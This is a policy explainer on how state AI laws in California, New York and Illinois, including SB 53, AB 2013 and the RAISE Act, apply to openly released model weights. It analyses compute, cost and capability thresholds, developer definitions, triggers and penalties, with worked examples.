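# How state AI bills can burden openly released models, and how drafting can avoid it

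## Open-weight models and the state laws that can reach them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Since 2024, California, New York and Illinois have enacted AI safety and transparency laws that place duties on the people and companies that make models. Some of these duties suit a company that runs its model as an online service much better than they suit someone who has published the weights and no longer controls them.

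### What publishing the weights does

A developer trains a model by feeding data through it and adjusting the weights after each batch to improve its outputs. The model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and several state laws use it to decide which models are large enough to regulate. The finished weights are easy to move. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 14 gigabytes, and a well-equipped home computer can run it with free software. The largest models need specialised processors, which anyone with the money can rent.

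A person who has a model's weights can do almost everything with the model that its developer can. They can run it privately, fine-tune it (train it further on new data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost), and republish the altered weights under another name. They can also train a different model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new language or the vocabulary of a medical specialty. It can also remove refusals that the developer trained into the model, such as refusals to help with weapons.

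The publisher of an open-weight model loses most of the control that an online service provides. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers handles every request itself, so it can log and filter requests, suspend accounts, or quickly replace the model. A downloaded copy runs on someone else's machine and sends nothing back, so the publisher cannot monitor it or switch it off. Deleting the download page stops new downloads from that page, but existing copies keep working, and their holders can upload them elsewhere. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to download it.

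Licences give a publisher limited control over a model after release. The publisher can sue someone who breaks the licence terms, but it first has to learn of the breach and find the person. Ending a licence withdraws permission but does not remove copies already downloaded, and many licences do not let the publisher withdraw permission at all. Slater (2026), in the Tech Policy Press article *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes lasting permission as part of how widely used open source software works, with the original developer generally unable to withdraw it from people who have already downloaded the work.

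Before release, the publisher decides what data to train on, how to test the model, what documentation to write, which licence to choose, and whether to publish at all. Slater points out that open projects can carry out safety testing and secure development like anyone else. After release, the publisher can still post a warning or an improved version. A drafter who wants to reach open releases has to work mainly with these steps.

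### Open weights and open source

People often use "open weight" and "open source" interchangeably, and in a statute that confusion can change who has to comply. "Open weight" means that anyone can get the model's weights, while "open source" means that the licence lets every recipient use, study, modify and redistribute the work.

Many open-weight models come with an open-source licence, but others have terms that forbid commercial use or particular purposes. The publisher may also withhold the training data and training code. Recipients can then run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, and many open-source advocates would not call it open source.

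If a bill exempts "open-source models", a researcher who publishes weights for non-commercial use only would not qualify, although she has no more control over the copies than a publisher who uses a fully permissive licence. If the drafter is concerned with what a publisher can still control, the exemption should depend on whether the weights are available for download. The licence is a better test when the aim is to protect a shared body of freely reusable work.

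### Who does what

Between the first training run and the person typing a question, there are five roles to keep apart:

- The trainer produces the original weights.
- The fine-tuner takes existing weights and trains them further.
- The host runs a hosting platform, a website that offers model weights or source code for download.
- The deployer builds the model into a product or service, such as a customer-service assistant or a photo editor.
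- The user gives the model inputs and receives its outputs.

With a closed commercial chatbot, one company usually trains, fine-tunes and deploys the model. It has a contract with each user, and nobody hosts the weights for download. In an open release, the developer, fine-tuner, host, deployer and user may be strangers in five countries, with no contract beyond a licence file. One person can also fill several roles, such as a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home and then runs it. A "downstream user" is anyone who runs, changes or redistributes a released model, including fine-tuners, deployers and end users.

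Different parties in this chain know and control different things. The trainer knows what went into the model but cannot see what a deployer does with it two years later. The deployer knows its customers but may know little about the training data. A host can remove a model's page, though it may never have run the model. A bill that puts every duty on "the developer" in effect treats one party as having all of this knowledge and control.

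### How a bill can burden open releases without mentioning them

Slater argues that the central fault in many technology bills is the assumption that one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. His clearest example, which comes from outside AI, is California's Digital Age Assurance Act, enacted in 2025. It requires providers of operating systems to collect a user's age or birth date when the user sets up an account, and to pass an age range on to applications. Apple and Microsoft already have account systems that can do this. Nonprofits, small teams and volunteers maintain hundreds of versions of Linux, a free operating system, and many of these versions have no central accounts. The burden arose even though nothing in the Act was written against open source, and legislators have since revised the text to take account of such projects.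 Slater supports openness, but his point holds regardless of his views, because a duty to act at account set-up assumes that there is an account.

AI bills can impose duties that the publisher of an open-weight model may be unable to meet. The original California AI Transparency Act, SB 942, required a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled the labelling of AI-generated images, video and audio, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. A company with thirty commercial licensees can do this by sending a letter and blocking an account. A publisher whose licence grants everyone lasting permission may have no legal power to revoke it, and cannot disable a copy that someone has already downloaded.

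An online service can turn away customers in a state whose law it does not want to follow. A publisher of open weights could block downloads from that state, but could not stop someone elsewhere from passing on a copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have together set a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states and nationwide. Large companies choose to operate in those states, but an openly released model can spread there even if its publisher does not. Small publishers face the same problem wherever a statute covers them.

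### The four parts of a statute that decide the matter

Whether a law burdens an open release depends on its definition, trigger, duty and penalty, read together. A duty that no open publisher could perform does not harm a volunteer who falls outside the definition, and a very broad definition may be tolerable if the law only requires posting a short form online.

A law's definition of "covered developer", the person or company on whom it places duties for making a model, determines who must comply and for which models. Some definitions depend on scale. California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Other definitions depend on what a system does or who can access it, and these can cover small developers, including hobbyists. The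 California AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which uses the term "covered provider", originally covered only providers with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed that minimum this September, so the Act now extends to any person who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California.

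A law's trigger is the event that makes a duty apply. In SB 53 the trigger is often to "deploy" a model, which the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, defines to include making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying (*California SB 53*, 2025). Publishing weights closely fits that definition. AB 2013, California's law on training data, can be triggered again when others modify a released model. Developers must post their disclosure before making a system or a substantial update publicly available to Californians, according to a commentary site's account of the law, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Fine-tuning can count as a substantial update, and the law treats people who substantially modify a system as developers. One open release may therefore lead to dozens of separate disclosure duties, each falling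 on a different fine-tuner.

For open releases, the main thing to check about a duty is whether the covered person can finish it at publication. A publisher can do this with SB 53's basic transparency report, which calls for a release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few similar items that can be posted beside the weights. SB 942's revocation rule, by contrast, required continuing control. Incident reporting falls in between. SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. An open publisher can comply, but it will discover only the incidents other people bring to its notice, so the state will learn less from it than from a company that can read its own logs.

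A law's penalty provisions determine how much a mistake costs and who can pursue it. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeat violations (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Those sums are aimed at companies that can pay them. AB 2013 has no penalty clause, and a legislative committee's analysis cited by Popular AI says it would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law. A small publisher therefore cannot look up what an inadequate disclosure would cost. Someone who earns nothing from a release has little reason to take even a modest legal risk and may decide not to publish.

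### The laws and their present status

Four of the measures belong to one line of development. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was meant to prevent catastrophic harms from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he disagreed with a threshold aimed at the largest models and thought it lacked adequate supporting data, according to Cooley's *California's New AI Laws Focus on Training Data Content Transparency* (2024). He then commissioned an expert report whose recommendations shaped SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills and describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark Laws for AI Transparency*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that SB 53 requires developers to publish risk frameworks, disclose more about how they assess catastrophic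 risk, and report certain safety incidents.

New York came next with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after the legislature agreed to changes, but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole article with one closely aligned with SB 53, so summaries of the original bill are out of date. Illinois followed this summer with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. It goes further than the other two laws in one respect, by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway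 and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The two remaining California laws concern information about data and content, and they matter more to small publishers because neither has a compute threshold. The first, AB 2013, requires public summaries of training data. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has challenged the law as compelled speech. A federal judge refused in March to block enforcement against the company, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal on November 18. The second, the AI Transparency Act, began as SB 942. AB 853 extended it to hosting platforms, among others, and SB 1000 then rewrote much of it.

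| Law or bill | Year | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Never became law; the governor vetoed it | Cooley |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| California AB 2013 | 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026; appeal undecided as of November 28 | Popular AI |
| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942, AB 853, SB 1000) | 2024, 2025, 2026 | In force; SB 1000 took effect on September 30, 2026 | Morrison Foerster |
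| New York RAISE Act | 2025, amended March 2026 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |

AB 853's duties for hosting platforms begin on January 1, 2027, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act Becomes Operative*, which appeared before SB 1000 became law. California's Department of Technology has until the same date to recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The statute requires the department to consider input from the open-source community, among others, and the department invited comments until June on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The recommendations do not change the law by themselves, but drafters in other states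 who copy the current definitions should know that California is reviewing them.

### Five example releases

Drafting choices are easier to judge by their effect on particular people than on "the open-source community", which ranges from students to some of the world's largest companies. The five releases below are invented, with sums and sizes chosen so that the laws in the table apply differently to each.

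- Release A: a volunteer fine-tunes an image model and posts the weights free of charge. She has no revenue and no legal department, and she does not know who downloads her work.
- Release B: a university releases a text model with 7 billion parameters, which here is another word for weights. It trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments into which software divides text.
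- Release C: a startup with $20 million in annual revenue downloads a model that took 2×10^26 operations to train. It spends another 10^24 operations on fine-tuning and republishes the result. Its own share of the work equals half of one percent of the original training compute.
- Release D: a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trained that original model and published its weights. The training compute is twice SB 53's threshold.
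- Release E: a hub, meaning a hosting platform, offers all four models for download. It trained none of them, but it is the only party here that can take down the download pages for all four.

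## Setting the threshold: which models a bill covers

Legislators writing a bill about catastrophic risk have good reason to cover release D, the large company's model, and little reason to cover the volunteer or the university. The threshold in the bill's definition separates them. Legislators have tried three measures: how much computation went into training, what that computation cost, and how well the finished model performs.

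SB 53 offers a standard for comparing the three measures. According to the California Department of Technology, the statute's yearly review of definitions favours simple tests that people can apply before training or deploying a model and that outsiders can verify. Publishers of open weights most need to be able to apply the test early, because they cannot withdraw a model if they later find that the law covers it. A threshold should also separate dangerous models from harmless ones, which is difficult with all three measures.

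### Training compute

In a "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A standard estimate of the computation needed to train one is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

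Training release B, the university's model, takes 6 × (7×10^9) × (2×10^12) = 8.4×10^22 operations. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 is about 1,200 times higher. A dense model with 400 billion parameters uses 2.4×10^12 operations per token, so it would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8×10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

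Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula has to use the active parameters, meaning those that process a given token, instead of the total. A comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* puts the active share of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, at about one parameter in thirty.

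This greatly changes the result. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the same one-in-thirty ratio, and 15 trillion training tokens. About 33 billion parameters are active, so training takes about 3×10^24 operations. Someone who used the total parameter count would get 9×10^25 and think the model was just short of SB 53's threshold. The model would actually need about 500 trillion training tokens to reach it. A parameter count in a press release is therefore a poor guide to whether a statute covers a model.

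The formula also leaves out some computation, such as what a model uses to generate answers during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which it learns from scores on those answers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It does not mention abandoned runs, or computation that a different model used to write training data. Two careful developers near the threshold could therefore reach different totals, and a bill can prevent this by listing which computation counts.

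Compute still does well on the first two of SB 53's criteria, because a developer has to budget for it before training starts and it is a single number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a notification requirement and closer evaluation, whose results can then inform which safeguards to require. The paper also advises regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

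Outside verification is harder. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters but cannot tell from the weights how many tokens the developer trained it on. A state would have to rely on the publisher's documentation or ask the publisher for training records.

### Training cost

A cost test bases coverage on what a model costs to build, which is also a rough guide to whether its developer can afford lawyers and auditors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, used a cost test alongside its compute test. It priced the computation at average cloud market rates at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A university using donated processor time would therefore be treated the same as a company paying for its own. The test counts only the cost of computation, not salaries or data.

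A fixed dollar threshold permits more computation as hardware becomes cheaper. If one specialised processor performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million processor-hours and costs $139 million. If the rental price falls to $1, the same run costs $69 million, which is below SB 1047's threshold of $100 million. This protects small publishers, but a model the state once wanted to cover can fall outside the bill a few years later.

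The table applies the $2 price to four models.

| Model | Training operations | Assumed cost | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26 (SB 53)? | Above 10^26 and $100 million (SB 1047)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release B, 7 billion parameters | 8.4×10^22 | $0.1 million | No | No | No |
| Trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 3×10^24 | $4 million | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | $53 million | Yes | No | No |
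| Release D | 2×10^26 | $278 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Training cost is a weaker indicator of danger than compute. An efficient developer can stay below a cost threshold with a better model than a wasteful developer builds above it. Cost is also hard for outsiders to verify, because they cannot see the developer's invoices and market rates vary with region and contract length.

Some bills, such as Michigan's House Bill 4668, use cost alone. It covers developers that have spent $100 million or more over the past year and at least $5 million on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. At the prices assumed here, $5 million buys about 3.6×10^24 operations, less than a twenty-fifth of SB 53's threshold. The $100 million condition excludes universities and most startups, but the bill could still cover a large company that publishes many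 medium-sized open models, even if none of them is near the frontier.

### Measured capability

A statute could cover any model that scores above a set level on a benchmark, a standard collection of test questions or tasks. Testing capability directly seems natural because the harm legislators fear depends on what a model can do. An efficient developer could not avoid coverage by spending less, and a large but weak model would not be covered.

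The difficulty is writing the test into a law that will last. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, as the leading models come to score so high that the results no longer distinguish them. Their statistical method puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. A legislature could refer to such a scale instead of naming one benchmark. But a high general score does not show that a model can help someone build a weapon, and a specialised model could help with that despite a low general score.

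A developer also learns the score only after it has spent the money on training. The result can depend on how hard the testers try, since the same model may do much better with search tools or more attempts at each question. Other people can also improve an open-weight model after release, so a publisher who tested honestly and found a score below the line could later see a stranger's modified version score above it. A bill that uses a capability test should say that the publisher's status depends on the version it released.

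Open releases have one advantage here, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can repeat the test. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the access the company gives them.

AI companies are considering another measure, pretraining loss, for their own use. It measures how well a model predicts ordinary text after the first stage of training, with lower loss meaning better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what models learn through reinforcement learning,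 such as how to solve science problems and write code. A statute that relied on loss alone would therefore treat two models with the same loss alike, even though their abilities could differ widely.

### The comparable-performance clause in SB 1047

California came close to enacting a capability test in 2024. Early drafts of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also covered a model if its training compute was large enough that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Even if a covered model never did any harm, a new Frontier Model Division would have reviewed its developer's annual certification reports under the April version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024).

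The clause had a sensible purpose, since without it a developer could use better methods to build an equally capable model with less computation and avoid the law. But the standard of comparison stayed fixed at 2024 while training methods kept improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result to about a sixth each year. At that rate, matching the 2024 model would take 1.7×10^25 operations in 2025, 2.8×10^24 in 2026 and 4.6×10^23 in 2027. In 2028 it would take 7.7×10^22, slightly less than the university used for release B.

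These figures extend an average rate over several years, and progress may well be slower for models with only a few billion parameters. Whatever the exact dates, a clause that at first covered a handful of companies would have come to cover universities and then hobbyists, without another vote. Each developer would also have had to predict, before training, how its model would compare with one it might not have access to.

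By June the bill had dropped the clause and added the $100 million cost test to the 10^26 figure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) presented the cost test as the answer to fears about small developers and noted that only future legislation could change it. The final bill let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027, but a model still had to cost more than $100 million, adjusted each year for inflation, to be covered. Fine-tuned models had lower figures of their own. Even if the agency had lowered the compute figure as methods improved, the bill would not have covered release B, which cost about $100,000 on the assumptions above.

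### The thresholds that became law

SB 53 kept the 10^26 figure but dropped the cost test, and it uses a separate revenue test to determine which developers have heavier duties. Its compute threshold applies only to foundation models, which the statute defines as trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only to predict the shapes of proteins would probably not be covered, however much computation its training used.

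Late amendments narrowed the bill by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. They also replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered with recommendations to the legislature. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he had asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts. SB 53 still relies on one fixed number. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

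New York began with a definition closer to SB 1047's. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million and had a separate rule for distilled models. The amended act follows SB 53 instead, and Illinois's SB 315 uses the same 10^26 threshold. A publisher near the threshold can therefore do one calculation for all three states, which helps those without a legal department.

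Future bills may set different thresholds. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic, which was circulating in Congress in October, set its threshold at 10^25 operations. The technology investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover much smaller startups, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. At the prices assumed above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. In November California's government went further and recommended baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", in the words of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A bill that adopted that phrase without a threshold could cover even a very small company that publishes weights.

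### Which open-weight models are above 10^26

There is no official list of the models covered. SB 53 does not create a public register of frontier models, and the transparency report it requires has no entry for training compute, so readers cannot tell from the report how far a model exceeds the threshold.

Outsiders can apply the formula to well-documented models. Llama 3.1 405B is below 10^26 operations by a factor of about 2.6. A trillion-parameter model as sparse as Kimi K2 is below it by a factor of more than thirty, unless its developer used far more than 15 trillion tokens or a great deal of reinforcement learning. If the publisher of an open-weight model withholds the token count, outsiders can only guess how much compute was used to train it. A legislature that wants to know how many open releases its bill would cover could ask publishers for the number of active parameters, the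 number of training tokens, and the operations spent on later training.

The number of models above any fixed threshold will probably grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, concludes that regulators will have to cope with many qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time. As computation becomes cheaper, some universities and small companies will cross a threshold set for the largest developers of 2024.

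### Frontier models below the line

Raising the threshold would worsen a different problem, which is that highly capable models can fall below it. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. He attributed most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which makes it close to what SB 53 counts.

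The word "most" allows for exceptions, and the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. He had earlier guessed that the company's Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 operations, but he now thinks that several of them were probably below 10^26. A well-informed outsider had apparently misjudged which side of the legal threshold those models fell on, and a state official working from public information could easily make the same mistake.

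The statement matters under SB 53. A company that has trained one model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, but it has to file transparency reports and incident reports only for its frontier models. The statute encourages incident reports for other foundation models but doesn't require them. Some of the most capable models on the market may fall outside these duties unless computation inherited from an earlier model counts towards the total. Anthropic can still report on them voluntarily.

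As a proxy for risk, the 10^26 threshold now errs mainly by leaving out capable models. A general-purpose model trained with that much compute this year is likely to be powerful, so the threshold still covers few harmless models. But it does little to show which models below it are dangerous. An open-weight model could match one of the smaller Claude models and fall outside all three state laws, even though its publisher would have less control over misuse than Anthropic has.

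Compute still ranks models from the same year fairly well. Kaplan describes it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and among developers using similar methods in the same year, the one with more compute will usually build the stronger model. But compute works badly as a fixed standard across several years, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

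### Combining the tests

Lowering the threshold in response to Anthropic's figures will, if done alone, bring in more small publishers. At 10^25, a bill would cover Llama 3.1 405B and many models from startups, and it could still miss an efficient model just below the threshold. A second test can limit these problems, but whether the bill joins the two tests with "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers.

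When a bill joins two tests with "and", a model has to meet both, so the stricter test sets the threshold. Suppose a bill covers models above 10^25 operations that also cost more than $50 million to train. At $2 per processor-hour, $50 million buys 3.6×10^25 operations, so the cost test sets the threshold and the compute figure has no effect. The drafter should do this calculation before negotiating over either number. When a bill joins the tests with "or", meeting either one is enough, so the looser test sets the threshold. The comparable-performance clause is a looser test that also loosens every year, so it can bring more models under the bill over time.

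A bill aimed at capable models but not at hobbyists is better designed if it applies the tests in stages. A compute or cost floor, fixed in the statute, first excludes everyone the legislature never means to cover. A capability test then decides which models above the floor carry the heavier duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* likewise advises using compute as a filter and evaluation for the closer judgment. The floor can be well below 10^26 if the first stage requires little more than a notice with a few facts about the model. The publisher of Release B would never have to run an evaluation, but the publisher of an efficient and very capable model could not avoid one merely by staying under 10^26.

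Such a bill will need updating, and it should say who may change each number. An agency can safely be allowed to raise the threshold as computation gets cheaper, since that only releases people from duties. Lowering it would impose duties on people who had no reason to follow the debate, so there is a good case for leaving that decision to the legislature. SB 1047 gave much the same protection by letting an agency change the compute figure while keeping the $100 million test in the statute.

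A change to the threshold should also apply only to models released after it takes effect. If a model's status depends on the threshold in force when its publisher released the weights, the publisher can determine once whether the bill covers the model and keep the calculation on file. Otherwise, a lower threshold could place new duties on a publisher whose model has been circulating for three years and who can no longer retest or change the copies other people hold.

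## Defining the developer: who must comply

Even when a threshold determines which models a statute covers, the statute must also define who has to comply. It does this by specifying what a person must have done to the model and a trigger, usually making the model available in some way. Loose wording in this definition does little harm when the threshold is as high as SB 53's, because very few people have done anything to a model that large. AB 2013, the training-data law, has no threshold, so whether a volunteer has to comply depends on the actions and trigger it specifies.

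### The verb

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The definition includes a person who intends to use the necessary computing power but has not yet done so, so a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it never releases the model. But someone who fixes a bug in the training software or translates the documentation has not trained the model, and neither has a website that hosts the weights.

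AB 2013 uses broader verbs to define a developer. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system or service for use by members of the public. The California AI Transparency Act defines its covered providers with a similar phrase, "creates, codes, or otherwise produces".

The word "codes" is a poor fit for open projects. A popular project may have two hundred contributors, most of whom wrote a few lines, and on a literal reading each of them codes an AI system. It is more sensible to read the word as meaning coding the whole system. The developer's duty to describe its training data supports this reading, since a contributor who trained nothing has no such data to describe. Volunteers shouldn't need a lawyer to work this out, and one sentence in the bill can exclude people who only contribute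 code, data or documentation to a project whose release someone else controls.

The word "trains" is hard to apply when several parties develop a model together. Suppose a university supplies the processors, a startup runs the training and a foundation pays for it. The startup trained the model, the university arguably did too, and the foundation may have initiated the training. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Either state could therefore treat volunteers who pool their computers as one developer, but neither definition specifies which member must publish the report. A bill could let joint developers choose one member to comply for all of them.

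The verb tense in the definition can also matter. The enacted Illinois definition covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, while California and New York use "has trained". A company that finished training last year could argue that it no longer trains anything. A court would probably reject this, because most duties arise at release, after training is over, but California's wording avoids the argument with no downside.

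AB 2013's definition of a developer covers fine-tuners because it includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system. The bill defines a substantial modification as a new version or update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning".

Colorado took a different approach in SB 205, its 2024 law on AI systems that influence decisions such as hiring and lending. According to LexBlog, a modification counted under that law only if it was deliberate and resulted in a new or reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Someone who made a lending model run faster would not have become a developer, but someone who retrained it on a different group of borrowers might have. This test excludes harmless changes, but a fine-tuner has to predict the risk before she knows whether the law applies to her. Under AB 2013,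 she can find out by comparing the model before and after her changes.

### The trigger

SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024) defined deploying as *using* a high-risk system, which describes the customer rather than the supplier. If a legislator copied Colorado's definition into a bill modelled on SB 53, the duties meant to apply at release would instead apply when someone runs the model, and publishing its weights might not trigger any duties.

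SB 53 treats a model as deployed regardless of payment or the number of recipients, so offering a free download counts, as does giving a copy to a single outside company. The definition excludes access given mainly so that a third party can develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois adds researching it. This lets a developer give a university team early access for testing without publishing a report. The exception is of little use for an open release, because a publisher who lets everyone download the weights would struggle to show that most people do so to study them. It also covers only research on the model itself, so giving a hospital the model to analyse patient records would not qualify.

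AB 2013 applies when someone makes a system or a substantial modification "publicly available to Californians for use", whether or not anyone pays for it. A system posted on a public download page is publicly available even if few people visit the page, but a copy sent privately to one client is not.

For a drafter who wants to protect volunteers, the developer's revenue is a better test than the model's price. A bill that covered only paid models would exempt release A, the volunteer's image model, but it would also exempt release D, because large companies give open weights away too.

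### SB 53's two tiers

SB 53 places basic duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties centre on a "frontier AI framework", a published document in which the company explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

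| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Report at release | Seven basic items, including a way to contact the developer, supported languages and intended uses | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Publish it, comply with it, review it yearly, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
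| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework |
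| Employees who work on safety incidents | Do not retaliate against those who report serious dangers, and notify them of their rights | Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty in the AI chapter | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Gluck notes that the transparency report requirement applies to any firm that has trained a frontier model, whether large or small. The civil penalty in the California Legislature's text applies only to large firms, so a startup that omits the report breaks the law but faces no fine under that provision. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue a frontier developer of any size and may recover attorney's fees, and the Act leaves remedies under other laws in place.

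### How the revenue line moved, and whom it helps

In early July 2025, SB 53 defined a "large developer" by training compute alone. Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September 11 the threshold had risen to $500 million, and the committee's later analysis listed the increase among several changes made in response to opponents. The same round of changes created the lighter tier of requirements for frontier developers below the threshold.

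These changes added duties for some small companies. Under the July amendments, the transparency duties applied only to large developers, so a startup with a frontier model and $60 million in revenue would have had none. Under the enacted law, it must report incidents and publish a basic report. The companies that gained were those with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which now have only the basic duties instead of the full set.

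The test counts revenue but not investment. A startup that has raised $2 billion and earns $50 million a year is in the lower tier, although it can easily afford lawyers. At the prices assumed for the thresholds above, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so any developer that has paid for one is well funded. In practice, the test separates established companies from new ones. That may be reasonable, since new companies have fewer compliance staff, but their models can be just as dangerous.

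SB 53 does not exempt non-profits. A non-profit laboratory with a frontier model has at least the basic duties, and because the statute does not define "gross revenues", it is unclear whether grants and donations count towards the $500 million threshold for the upper tier. A large private university can take in far more than that from tuition, research grants and hospitals, so if it trained a frontier model it would be in the upper tier, however small its AI laboratory was. To avoid this result, a drafter could exempt universities by name or count only revenue from AI.

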